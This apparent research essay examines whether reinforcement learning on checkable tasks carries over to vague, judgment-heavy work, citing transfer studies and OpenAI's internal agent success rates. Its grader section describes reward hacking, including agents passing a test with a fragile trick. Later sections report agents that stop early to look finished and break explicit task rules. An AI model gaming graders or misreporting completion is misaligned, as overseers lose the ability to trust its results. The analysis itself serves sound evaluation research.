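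A good consultant might draft several plans, with their costs, and let the trustees work out what they prefer by arguing over them. AI may be well suited to this, because it can produce drafts quickly and has no stake in any of them. If the trustees also let the AI choose the plan, though, they can judge later whether school visits went up, but not whether that was the right goal.

Benchmarks tend to leave such cases out by design. In the passage that Witkin quotes, METR explains that automatic scoring restricts the form a solution can take, which tends to make tasks less open-ended and reduces "the need for sensible value judgments". The judgment tasks of November 2026 only partly restore open-endedness and the need for judgment. METR's staff wanted an evaluation they could use and could recognize a useless one when they read it, whereas the museum's trustees might reject a plan and ask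 for the same one a few months later.

People may therefore stay involved in tasks with undecided goals, largely regardless of AI's ability, because even an AI as good as the best human consultant would have to wait for the trustees to decide what they want.

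## Whether reinforcement learning carries over to work that is hard to check

Most vaguely specified work can be done well or badly, even if no program can measure the difference. A maintainer comparing two working versions of the same code usually knows which one she prefers. AI developers want models to learn that kind of judgment, but the reinforcement learning behind recent gains in coding and mathematics needs an automatic way to check the model's work.

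Much of the dispute about the order of automation therefore depends on whether training AI on checkable work also makes it better at work that is hard to check. If it does, long, vaguely specified tasks should become automatable fairly soon after programming. Otherwise, developers need a separate training signal for each kind of work, and for some kinds they may not find one.

The gains could also carry over only in part. If each doubling of the horizon on checkable work brought only half a doubling on vaguer work, AI would keep improving at the vaguer work, but its horizon there would fall further behind.

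### Three kinds of transfer

Transfer means that practice on one kind of task improves performance on another. The tasks can differ in length, as when a model practises on bugs that take a person an hour to fix and then fixes one that would take a week. They can differ in domain, as when practice at algebra improves a model's programming. They can also differ in whether anyone can check them. For example, practice on code that has to pass tests might also make a model's code easier for people to read.

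A model trained only on short, automatically graded programming problems would need all of these to choose a good research programme in biology. Evidence for one is weak evidence for the others. If researchers train a model on mathematics and test it on programming, they learn little about work that is hard to check, because a program can grade both.

### The cost of training on long tasks

Developers wouldn't need transfer from short tasks if they could train directly on long ones. In a common form of reinforcement learning, the model attempts each task several times, say eight. Attempt *i* earns a reward *r*ᵢ at the end, usually 1 for success and 0 for failure, and the training program compares it with the other attempts at the same task:

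$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s}$$

Here *r̄* is the average reward of the eight attempts and *s* is their standard deviation. If two attempts succeed, each success has an *A* of 1.73 and each failure has an *A* of −0.58. Training then makes every action in the successful attempts more likely and every action in the failed ones less likely. If all eight fail, they all get the same reward, so the model learns nothing from the task.

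A task that takes a person ten working days, or 80 hours, is 480 times as long as a ten-minute task. Suppose the computation for an attempt grows in the same proportion, and the model succeeds at half of its attempts on ten-minute tasks but only 1% of its attempts on ten-day tasks. The same budget then buys very different amounts of practice:

| | Ten-minute tasks | Ten-day tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 1,000,000 | 2,083 |
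| Tasks, at eight attempts each | 125,000 | 260 |
| Tasks with at least one success and one failure | 124,000 | 20 |

The budget allows 480 times fewer attempts on the long tasks, but the number of tasks the model can learn from falls about 6,000-fold. Developers can narrow this difference by choosing long tasks that the model already completes fairly often.

Even when some attempts succeed, the reward doesn't show which actions led to it, a problem researchers call credit assignment. Comparing attempts in which the model made a choice with attempts in which it chose differently is one way to find out whether that choice matters. If *n* independent choices matter equally, none of them can change the chance of success by more than about 1/√*n*. For an effect of that size to be two standard errors from zero, the comparison needs roughly 4*n* attempts.

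A ten-minute task with ten such choices needs about 40 attempts. A ten-day task with 4,800 of them needs about 19,200, and each attempt takes 480 times as much compute, so the total is about 230,000 times higher. The model learns 480 times as many choices, so each one takes 480 times as much compute to learn. Real long tasks need less than this, because many of their choices are of the same few kinds and a model can learn those on short tasks. This is why Cotra's effective horizon can be much shorter than the task.

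Where an automatic check exists, time may be a tighter limit than money. In Epoch AI's trials, one attempt at rebuilding gotree took 14 hours and cost $251. At that price, eight attempts at each of 1,000 similar programs would cost about $2 million, which a large developer could afford. The attempt that ran for 19 days cost $2,600, so the same number of attempts at that price would cost about $21 million. But the model has to make new attempts after each update, and 100 successive rounds of 19 days would take more than five years. Developers can overlap the rounds, but the model then learns partly from attempts by an outdated version of itself.

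Some tasks also require expensive resources besides the model's own computation. An AI that plans $10 million experiments can't practise on a thousand of them without spending $10 billion. Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, thinks developers generally won't be able to train an AI on tasks as expensive as the ones they will use it for. He adds that skills from cheaper tasks might carry over fairly easily, and that some practice tasks could let the AI spend many times what the attempt itself costs.

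The survey by Chen and colleagues describes the same pattern across research on long tasks. A single reward at the end becomes less informative as tasks get longer, so researchers create signals for individual steps.

Training on demonstrations avoids the need for a reward. In *LIMI*, Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained a model on just 78 records of AI and people completing software and research tasks together. The records averaged 42,400 tokens (words or pieces of words). Sixty of the tasks came from working developers and researchers, and the other 18 from real changes to open-source code. The model scored 73.5% on AgencyBench, a benchmark for AI agents. They report that this was 53.7% better than models trained on 10,000 examples, which implies that those models scored about 48%.

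This suggests that a model can learn something about long work from very few examples if they are good. But someone has to do each task well for the model to have something to copy, so the method can't easily produce judgment better than the demonstrators'. The examples also came from software and research, so the result is poor evidence of transfer to other fields.

### Training on mathematics and testing elsewhere

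The best evidence on transfer between domains comes from experiments that train a model on only one subject. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, started from Qwen3-14B-Base, a model trained only to predict text. They trained one copy with reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, rewarding correct final answers. They trained another to imitate correct solutions written by a larger model (supervised fine-tuning).

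Both copies improved at mathematics, from an average of 27.7% to 53.8% with reinforcement learning and to 49.8% with imitation. Their results on other subjects differed much more:

| Test | Before training | Reinforcement learning | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (science questions) | 42.6 | 57.7 | 55.9 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 65.4 | 68.6 |
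| HeadQA (medical questions) | 37.6 | 40.2 | 34.8 |
| CoQA (conversational questions) | 10.0 | 28.2 | 1.7 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 |

Reinforcement learning on mathematics improved every score, while imitation made the model worse at several tasks. Huan and colleagues compared more than 20 existing models and found that most of those that were good at mathematics had not improved at other things. The ones trained by reinforcement learning transferred their gains more consistently.

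Huan and colleagues attribute the difference to how much each method changes the model. With reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own successful attempts, so its behaviour on unrelated questions changes less. The words whose use changed most were connectives such as "but" and "so", which fits the idea that the model had learned a general way of reasoning.

The average gain on the first four tests in the table is 21 percentage points, but two-thirds of it comes from the planning test. Imitation raised the planning score just as much, so the untrained model probably had some simple problem on that test that almost any training would fix. Without the planning test, the average gain is about 9.5 points, which is still substantial for a model that practised only mathematics.

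Other experiments also found transfer, though it was uneven. In *REASONING GYM* (2025), a small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, was trained only on games. It stopped improving at the games early, yet it gained 21.8% on algebra and 13.1% on a set of cognitive puzzles. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) found that reinforcement learning on mathematics preserved a model's other skills better than imitation did, but produced only limited gains outside mathematics.

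The direction of transfer also seems to matter. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) trained specialist models in mathematics, programming, database queries and general reasoning, then calculated a minimum accuracy for each specialist in the other three domains. Nine of the 12 minimums were higher than the untrained model's. Training in mathematics raised the minimum in all three other domains, by as much as 25.9 points in general reasoning. Training in the other domains raised the minimum in mathematics little or not at all, and training on database queries lowered it by 4 points. These figures are statistical bounds, so a model's actual score may have changed by more or less.

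A program can check the answers to all these tests. A model also finishes them in minutes, so they don't show whether a skill learned on short tasks carries over to a project that lasts weeks.

### From checkable answers to open-ended ones

Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026, *Where and What to Reward?*) tested transfer from checkable to open-ended work more directly. They trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 prompts each, varying the type of prompt and the source of the reward separately. The prompts were competition mathematics problems, questions from many academic subjects, or open-ended requests like those people type into a chatbot. The reward came either from checking the final answer against a known one or from a reward model, a separate model trained to predict which answers people prefer.

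They then tested each copy on mathematics (MATH500), programming (HumanEval) and two benchmarks of open-ended conversation (AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard), on which a judge model compares the copy's answers with another model's:

| Prompts and reward | MATH500 | HumanEval | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics, answer check | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
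| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Many subjects, answer check | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Many subjects, reward model | 78.6 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

On mathematics and programming, the choice of prompts and reward made little difference. The copy trained on chat was never given a correct answer, yet it did about as well on MATH500 as the copy trained on mathematics. But on conversation, the copy trained with answer checks did far worse, and more of the same training didn't help. A model trained with answer checks on 46 times as many prompts scored only 30.3 on AlpacaEval 2.

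Yin and colleagues emphasize that this transfer levels off, but the table shows that training on mathematics alone still produced 71% of the Arena-Hard gain from direct training on chat, and 45% of the AlpacaEval 2 gain. However, training on 1,000 chat prompts was enough to reach 34.8 on AlpacaEval 2, a higher score than five times as many mathematics problems produced.

The size of the remaining gap depends on the judge. When Yin and colleagues replaced their judge with Gemini 3.8 Flash, the chat-trained copy's lead over the mathematics-trained copy fell from 31 points to 13 on AlpacaEval 2 and from 15 to 8 on Arena-Hard. The order stayed the same, and they found a similar order with a model twice as large.

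The experiment used only small models, which wrote a single answer without extended reasoning and did no long tasks. A good chatbot answer is also much easier to recognize than a good research plan. The results are decent evidence that training with an answer check doesn't teach a model everything people value in an answer, but they don't show how far judgment about large projects would lag.

It is also unclear what the training added. A base model has already been trained on a vast amount of text, so a little reinforcement learning may mostly bring out abilities it has but rarely uses. Most of the mathematics gain appeared after only 1,000 chat prompts, which fits this explanation. But the trained copies solved more problems from a hard mathematics contest even when every model had 32 tries at each, so the training did more than make them give their usual best answer more often. If early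 training mainly brings out existing abilities, its broad benefits may not continue as developers scale it up.

### Graders for work without a right answer

Developers can also try to grade open-ended work with a rubric, which splits quality into questions that are easier to answer than "is this good?" For a proposed drug trial, the questions might be whether the plan includes a control group and whether it justifies the number of patients. A grading model answers each question, and the total score becomes the reward. This works to the extent that the questions cover what matters, and a plan could get full marks even if the drug was not worth testing.

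Another approach is to have a model judge the whole answer. Yin and colleagues used a small model to decide whether answers to questions in subjects such as economics matched the known answers, which let them train on answers that simple matching rules can't compare. A judge without a known answer has to recognize a good answer on its own, and may miss the same errors as the model it is grading. Chen and colleagues cite work showing that models don't reliably improve their reasoning by correcting themselves without outside information.

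*Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation* (2025) turns open-ended prompts into multiple-choice questions, so that a program can check the model's choices and reward the correct ones. But someone must already know which option is best. Choosing the better of two museum plans is also easier than writing one, and practice at choosing may not make a model much better at writing them.

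A reward model learns from people's choices instead. People compare pairs of answers, and the model learns to score the preferred answer higher. If two scores differ by *d*, such models typically predict that people will prefer the higher-scoring answer with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}$$

A score difference of 2 therefore means a predicted 88% chance that the higher-scoring answer is preferred. Once trained, the reward model can score millions of answers without further human work. Training with this reward model produced the best conversation scores in the experiment by Yin and colleagues. Two smaller reward models led to similar scores on Arena-Hard but lower ones on AlpacaEval 2, about 54 instead of 61.

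This approach is harder to apply to long tasks. If an expert needs an hour to judge each research plan, 5,000 comparisons of two plans take 10,000 hours, or five years of full-time work. The expert may also be wrong about which plan will succeed, and the reward model would then learn to prefer plans that look promising to experts.

Rewards for intermediate steps address credit assignment. Suppose *V* is the model's chance of eventually succeeding from a given point. An action that takes the project from one point to the next earns

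$$r_t = V_{t+1} - V_t$$

An action that raises the estimated chance of success from 40% to 55% gets a reward of 0.15, and one that lowers it from 40% to 20% gets −0.20. Over a whole attempt, these rewards add up to the final result minus the starting estimate, so they favor the same outcome as a single reward for the final result, while also showing which actions helped or hurt.

The difficulty is knowing *V*. A developer can estimate it by restarting the task from the same point many times and counting the successes. With 25 restarts, the typical error is up to 10 percentage points. Doing this each morning of a ten-day task would take as much work as nearly 140 complete attempts, all to score one attempt. A trained model can estimate *V* with much less work, but then the reward is only as good as the model's estimates.

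### How models exploit a flawed grader

Training pushes a model towards whatever the grader scores highly, including answers it overrates. If the grader's errors vary as much as the answers' true quality and are unrelated to it, favouring the highest-scoring answers raises true quality on average by only half as much as it raises the score.

Systematic flaws are worse, because a model can learn to exploit them. Suppose honest attempts earn full marks 20% of the time, while one attempt in 10,000 uses a trick that always earns full marks. If each round of training makes a strategy more common in proportion to its average reward, the ratio of trick attempts to honest ones grows fivefold each round. After six rounds, the trick accounts for 61% of attempts. A person who reviewed a few hundred attempts at the start would probably have missed it.

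Automatic checks have such flaws too. In METR's NanoGPT study, some agents passed the test with a trick that the contest's maintainer would have rejected as too fragile. A developer can repair a bad test once someone finds the trick, but a grader that scores confident prose above sound reasoning may need retraining, and its replacement may have the same bias.

Yin and colleagues checked whether longer answers explained the gain. Their models wrote longer answers after training with the reward model on more open-ended prompts, and judges often score long answers higher. But the chat-trained model still led the mathematics-trained one on Arena-Hard by 77.0 to 62.8 after they corrected for length and formatting, so length doesn't explain its advantage. The lead was much smaller under a different judge, which suggests that part of the gain was specific to one judge.

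Chen and colleagues also warn that if the signals used to train long-running agents and the tests used to evaluate them measure progress in the same way, they will share the same errors. A model could then seem to be getting better at judgment when it was only getting better at scoring well on both.

### Where judgment comes from

Greenblatt has a tentative explanation for why AI's judgment has improved more slowly than its other skills. He thinks a model acquires judgment mainly from pretraining, the initial stage of learning to predict huge amounts of text, or from reinforcement learning in the same domain. He doesn't think judgment learned in one domain currently carries over well to another. Where developers have done little reinforcement learning, judgment would then improve only as fast as pretraining does, which he estimates is two or three times slower than AI progress overall.

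If those ratios applied to time horizons that double every 3.6 months, judgment would double every 7 to 11 months. Checkable work would improve about tenfold in a year and judgment two- or threefold. These figures only illustrate the claim, since nobody has measured judgment on such a scale.

Greenblatt bases his view mostly on using AI for his own research and engineering projects, but one of his observations complicates it. He finds that poor judgment limits the quality of AI's code even on very well-specified jobs. AI developers use reinforcement learning heavily for programming, so if practice in the domain were enough, models should have learned good taste in code by now. They probably haven't because tests reward code that works, whether or not anyone can maintain it. The experiment by Yin and colleagues also suggests that the reward matters, since changing it improved conversation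 even when the prompts stayed the same.

So a model may need to be trained both in the right domain and with a reward that depends on the quality in question. This condition is stricter than Greenblatt's, but developers could try to meet it by training models on the thousands of decisions maintainers make to accept or reject AI-written changes.

People who expect broad transfer can point out that judgment combines several skills. Choosing a good experiment partly involves working out what would follow if it failed and noticing that an earlier assumption no longer holds. Those are general reasoning skills, and the experiments with mathematics suggest that such skills carry over. Yin and colleagues checked the mathematics errors and found that training on chat had reduced reasoning mistakes from 26.6% of problems to 20%, almost as much as training on mathematics had.

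Greenblatt's own ranking of tasks also gives them some support. He thinks AI's performance drops much more when the AI can no longer easily check its own work than when its trainers can't easily check it either. If reinforcement learning improved judgment only where trainers could score it, we might expect the second drop to be larger. But developers may not have done much training yet on tasks that only they can check.

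Greenblatt suspects that some of what looks like bad judgment in AI is the result of poor rewards. A model may stop early, for example, because its training rewarded it for appearing finished. Better rewards could fix such behaviour quickly. He also expected pretraining to advance unusually fast in 2026, which by his account should make judgment improve faster too.

Models got better at designing evaluations over the past year, according to METR's ratings. This doesn't support either side, because newer models have usually had more of both kinds of training.

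### A test with pretraining held fixed

Kinniment and colleagues evaluated public models, which makes it hard to separate the possible causes. A developer may change the pretraining, the reinforcement learning and the scaffold in the same release.

A developer could separate them by giving one pretrained model more and more reinforcement learning on checkable tasks only, saving copies along the way. The developer would then test each copy on real decisions whose outcomes are known but don't appear in its training data, such as choosing which of two proposed experiments would be more useful. The developer would need about 800 decisions per copy to detect a difference of five percentage points between two copies. Judgment involves more than choosing between two options, so experts could also rate longer pieces of work, such as complete research plans, without knowing which copy wrote them.

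The developer would need to compare the model with two others. One is a copy trained directly on such decisions, to show how much improvement is possible. The other has more pretraining and the same reinforcement learning.

If transfer is broad, judgment should keep improving as training on checkable tasks grows, well beyond the early gains that almost any training brings, and this training should produce much of the gain that direct training on judgment does. On Greenblatt's account, judgment should soon level off while programming continues to improve, and only more pretraining or direct practice would raise it again. If the first result also held for projects lasting weeks, vague work would probably follow checkable work without a new training method. If the second held across several fields, developers would have to build a trustworthy grader for each field or wait for more pretraining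 to improve judgment.

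## Whether the lag shows in real work

In September 2026 OpenAI began publishing how often its AI agents complete the tasks its researchers assign them, and Google published a similar chart soon afterwards. These tasks are closer to ordinary work than METR's are, because nobody chose them to suit an AI, the instructions are as vague as those busy people normally give, and much of the work depends on code and decisions outsiders haven't seen. If messy work lags behind tidy programming, agents should do clearly worse on these tasks than on benchmark tasks of the same length.

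### How OpenAI counted successes

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, covers January to July. OpenAI used an "agentic classifier", an AI agent that sorts records, to judge whether coding agents had succeeded at what researchers asked. "Researcher" here means anyone in the research organization, including people who build infrastructure and manage projects. OpenAI grouped the tasks by the estimated time a human would have needed. It counted only tasks whose real outcome it could find, and excluded those with uncertain classifications. It also omitted chart points with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

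The human times are estimates, and OpenAI doesn't specify whether the imagined human is one of its own engineers or a competent newcomer. The filter on outcomes also removes some of the vaguest work, because it excludes any task whose success nobody can determine afterwards. The success rates are therefore better evidence about messy but checkable tasks than about judgment.

In the last six months of the data, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. An intervention could be a one-sentence clarification or an hour spent rescuing the work, and OpenAI doesn't separate the two. METR's agents get neither kind of help.

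In the same post, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This definition sets no success rate, so an agent can meet it and still fail at most of the day-long tasks it receives.

### Results from March to October

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) followed on 18 November. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports these success rates from it:

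| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* describes the tasks as completed without human intervention. This standard is stricter than September's, under which a task counted as a success even if someone had stepped in.

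In October, agents did better on tasks of four to eight hours than they did in March on tasks half as long. The task length at which they succeed 23% of the time therefore more than doubled in seven months. This comparison doesn't depend on the shape of the success curve, but it does assume that researchers gave agents similar tasks in both months.

Success also varied widely by kind of work. Infobae and TechRadar give most of the rates below, and *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report, adds those for technical questions and for training environments. Some rows are broad categories and others are particular jobs, so they may overlap:

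| Kind of work | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluating models | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving (running finished models for users) | 25% |

This order doesn't fit the view that checkable work comes first. Agents did worst at serving code, which an engineer can test by comparing its outputs and timing it, and did well at communication, even though a status report has no such test. Length may explain part of this, because answering a question usually takes less time than building a system. The classifier may also accept a fluent summary more readily than a program that crashes. And serving code usually runs on many computers at once, a kind of software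 that Greenblatt expected to be hard for AI.

### A 33-fold gap or a threefold one

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the writer Ramez Naam uses figures from OpenAI and Google to argue that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do at work. He estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about nine minutes at Google. Google's chart came out with Gemini 4 Argon, which Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced on 30 September. The chart covers only one period, so it is evidence about the size of the gap between benchmarks and real work, but not about growth.

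Naam compares these times with estimates based on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Among the models METR had tested, the 80% time horizon doubled with each rise of about five points on the index. Extending that rule to newer models gives a horizon of roughly nine hours for OpenAI, 33 times its internal figure, and roughly six hours for Google, 41 times its internal figure. He finds that the original AI 2027 scenario overestimated the horizon by a factor of more than 100.

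The nine- and six-hour figures are extrapolations. On the METR chart that Naam reproduces, the longest measured 80% horizon is four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview. Naam got his 16 minutes by raising OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools. He says these adjustments don't change his conclusions much.

Greenblatt made his estimate for Redwood Research in April, before either company published its data. He put the gap at twofold or threefold and said it wasn't growing rapidly, but he mentioned this in passing and didn't show a calculation. His other horizon estimates in the same passage are for 50% success, so he and Naam were probably measuring different gaps.

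### The choice of success rate

The November rates allow a rough estimate at both levels. Suppose each range of task lengths behaves like its geometric midpoint, 2.8 hours for the shorter tasks and 5.7 hours for the longer ones. Drawing METR's logistic curve through the two success rates for each month gives these horizons:

| Success rate | March | October | Growth in seven months | Doubling time |
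|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 2.6-fold | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3-fold | 19 months |

The October figure for 80% matches Naam's, which is partly luck, since he adjusted OpenAI's rates and this calculation doesn't.

In October, the 80% horizon was about eight times shorter than the 50% horizon, whereas on METR's tasks it is usually four to six times shorter. Success in real work therefore falls more gradually as tasks get longer, as one would expect if tasks of equal length vary more in difficulty. This makes the gap between benchmark and workplace look larger at 80% than at 50%. Naam's nine-hour estimate at 80% corresponds to roughly 35 to 53 hours at 50%, which is 16 to 24 times OpenAI's 2 hours 13 minutes.

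Direct measurements give a similar gap. In February, METR put the leading model's 50% horizon at about 12 hours, 14 times the March figure for OpenAI's research tasks. The press reported a horizon of one working week for METR's November update, 18 times the October figure for OpenAI's tasks. These ratios mix different companies' models and two versions of METR's tasks, so the small increase between them may mean nothing. They suggest that Greenblatt's estimate was too low, but they fit his view that the gap wasn't growing fast.

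### Whose hours

METR times people who are new to a project. On repairs to METR's own code, these newcomers took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. Kwa adds in a note for METR that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster than the people METR timed. An engineer at OpenAI might finish in 20 minutes what takes one of METR's contractors three hours.

If the classifier estimated times for OpenAI's own engineers, its horizons must be multiplied by 5 to 18 to be comparable with METR's. That would reduce the gap at 50% success from a factor of 16–24 to a factor of about 1–5, with Greenblatt's factor of two or three in the middle of that range. If the classifier instead estimated times for a competent newcomer, no correction is needed and the gap stays near a factor of 20.

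Naam puts this difference at up to tenfold and points out that his gaps are much larger. He is right at 80% success, where dividing his 33-fold gap by 10 still leaves a gap of about threefold. But Greenblatt estimated roughly a threefold gap, so the two may disagree mainly about whose hours to count. OpenAI could test this by timing a few of its engineers and a few new contractors on several dozen of the tasks its classifier has rated.

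### Requests that nobody could complete

People at work sometimes ask for things that can't be done, or describe what they want too badly for anyone to understand. METR tries to remove such tasks from its tests. Even a small share of them greatly shortens an 80% horizon, because an agent that can't do 10% of its tasks has to succeed at about 89% of the rest to reach 80% overall.

The table shows how much shorter the measured horizon becomes for the invented model from earlier in this report, whose success curve has a *β* of 0.6:

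| Share of impossible requests | Cut in the 50% horizon | Cut in the 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.1-fold | 1.4-fold |
| 10% | 1.3-fold | 2.2-fold |
| 15% | 1.5-fold | 5-fold |
| 20% | 1.8-fold | No horizon at any length |

Naam's adjustment is meant to remove this effect from the OpenAI figure. Whether it removes enough depends on the true share of hopeless requests, and an error of five percentage points in that share could change the answer by a factor of two. Some of these requests are also part of what makes real work hard. A good colleague would notice that a request made no sense and ask about it, so an agent that presses on regardless should be counted as failing.

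The benchmark figure may also be wrong. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* found that METR's own 80% horizons were ten times too long. If Naam's extrapolated nine hours are too long by the same factor, that correction alone would reduce the gap from 33-fold to about threefold.

These corrections overlap, so applying them all in full would be wrong. It would imply that agents do better on messy company work than on METR's tidy tasks, and I know of nobody who believes that. A 3- to 20-fold gap at 50% success seems the most reasonable reading. If horizons double every 3.7 months on both kinds of work, that gap means a delay of 6 to 16 months. Naam's full 33-fold gap would mean about 19 months.

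### Whether the gap is growing

Naam makes the stronger claim that the lag in real work is growing. He reports that the 80% horizon on OpenAI's internal tasks grew far more slowly between June and October than either the AI 2027 scenario or METR's trend would predict.

According to the Russian report, OpenAI's internal version of the capabilities index has risen 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year for the leading models since late 2024. At five points per doubling, OpenAI's benchmark trend implies a doubling every 3.7 months, or 3.8-fold growth between March and October. Over the same months, the 50% horizon on OpenAI's real tasks grew 2.6-fold and the 80% horizon grew 1.3-fold. The gap between the benchmark trend and real tasks therefore widened about 1.4-fold at 50% success and almost threefold at 80%.

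If the five-month doubling time holds, by about mid-2028 OpenAI's agents would complete half of the week-long tasks that researchers give them. If the 19-month doubling time holds, they would not complete 80% of those tasks until about 2038.

The slower rate is much less certain than the faster one. Both ranges in the November data lie far from 80% success, so the estimate depends on the slope of a line through two points. If agents had succeeded at 32% of the longer tasks in October instead of 35%, the calculated 80% horizon would have been 28 minutes instead of 16, even though the agents would have done worse. Kwa warns of the same problem in METR's own figures. The standard curve has only two adjustable numbers, so better results on long tasks can flatten it and lower the 80% horizon.

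OpenAI's charts divide tasks into several ranges of length, so Naam's estimate may be better founded than this one. But he compares June with October, and even the benchmark trend would produce only about one doubling in four months, which small changes in the tasks could hide.

According to Infobae, OpenAI warns that part of the improvement since March may come from changes in what researchers choose to delegate. In its September post, the company reported that researchers were using agents much more for technical help and for monitoring runs, the two jobs at which agents later had the highest success rates. A shift like this would make progress look faster than it was. Suppose agents succeed at 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of serving-code tasks, and never improve at either. If monitoring grows from a fifth of these tasks to half, the overall success rate still rises from 36% to 52%.

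OpenAI also reported that researchers were delegating more high-level and long-running work, which would make progress look slower. If the share of impossible requests rose from 5% to 15% as people tried more ambitious things, that alone would reduce the measured 80% horizon 3.6-fold, enough to hide seven months of growth at the benchmark's pace. The 50% horizon would fall only 1.3-fold. This could explain why the table shows healthy growth at 50% and almost none at 80%, but there is no direct evidence that it does.

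The company could remove the effect of changing tasks by saving a sample of the March requests, with the code as it stood then, and running October's agents on them. Until someone does this, the evidence for a growing gap is modest at 50% success and weak at 80%.

Naam complains that Anthropic has released no equally detailed data. METR's study of the company can't replace such data because it mainly measured progress on well-specified tasks.

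### What researchers still do themselves

OpenAI's staff use agents far more than you might expect from the success rates. The median researcher used about $2,400 of agent work a day at list prices in October, up 62% from September. Infobae reports that 27 of 28 researchers would rather work with the company's newest internal model than with a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024. In a survey of 101 people in the research organization, the median respondent would give up 40% of the team's staff, or 30% of its computing power, to keep the best coding agents for three months.

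These answers are hypothetical, and the respondents work for the company that makes the agents. Still, an agent that fails at half of its two-to-four-hour tasks can be very useful if its failures are easy to spot. But TechRadar reports that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take a person a lot of effort to correct.

OpenAI gives one example of people handing work over to AI agents. Several of its teams held sessions where researchers could get help with broken experiments, but attendance fell during 2026 and one team stopped holding them. Fixing these experiments depends heavily on the company's own systems, so it isn't tidy in METR's sense, but a researcher can usually tell at once whether an experiment runs. The need for context seems to have been less of an obstacle than the e-mail examples in Epoch AI's essay suggest, probably because the agents could read the code and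 error messages themselves.

People still make most of the decisions at OpenAI, which states that they set its research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. OpenAI sorted its agents' output using Epoch AI's list of the stages of AI research, from deciding what to work on to communicating results. High-level planning was still a minimal share of the output in August, although every category had grown since January. That small share doesn't prove that agents are bad at planning, since a decision takes far fewer words than a program.

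The company also asked researchers where the main ideas behind two of its models came from. The pretraining researchers credited people with every idea they considered central to GPT-6 Astra, released in September. They said they developed some of the ideas for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights. Another said the main idea was his own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring credited people with all the ideas they named for both models.

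This is some evidence that AI's contribution to ideas is growing, but it comes from a few people's memories of two models, and nobody has used it to estimate how fast that contribution is growing. OpenAI's researchers generally think they are still better than AI at choosing promising directions and at judging the quality of code, data and scientific writing. One of them said he had no confidence that his advantage in ideas would last.

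OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of its researchers' time and to become the main limit on progress. A lag in judgment would matter more as other work speeds up. Suppose a project takes ten weeks, eight for engineering and two for deciding what to build and interpreting the results. If agents make the engineering ten times as fast, the project takes 2.8 weeks, and deciding and interpreting go from 20% of the time to over 70%. Making the engineering another ten times as fast would save only about five days.

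### Two unpublished papers

In July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues tested whether AI agents could run a whole research project, which a success rate on separate requests can't show. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes how they asked the researchers behind two unpublished AI papers to write down the main questions their papers answered. They then gave leading AI agents the questions, thousands of dollars for computing and model use, and six days to produce a paper. Because the original papers were unpublished, the agents couldn't have seen the results in training or found them online. The original researchers, who had spent months on the same questions, reviewed the agents' papers.

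The authors rejected both papers without hesitation. Kirgis and colleagues spent more than 100 hours reading the agents' logs to find out why. The agents proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, but quickly dropped them after trying them on poor or artificial data. They gave up their most ambitious aims within the first day and never fundamentally changed course afterwards. Writing and running code was not the main problem.

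The agents also made poor use of warnings. They requested AI reviews, which raised many of the objections that the human experts later made, but they responded by adding caveats to their existing findings and continuing in the same direction. Both runs ended with over half of the budget for model use unspent and hours left before the deadline, although the agents could see how much remained and had instructions to use it.

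Giving up a good idea because of a bad experiment is a failure of judgment. Leaving half the budget unspent looks more like the early stopping that Greenblatt saw in his own trials, which he partly fixed with better prompts and a better scaffold. The agents also broke explicit rules on paper length, exploration time and how often to request reviews, so not all their failures came from vague instructions. A better scaffold might therefore have produced better papers, but it is hard to see how it would have helped the agents judge which abandoned ideas deserved a second attempt.

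The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to any other. The trial also had no human comparison, and a team of capable researchers given the same questions and only six days might have had its papers rejected too. Even if agents could satisfy such reviewers three times out of four, both papers would be rejected about 6% of the time.

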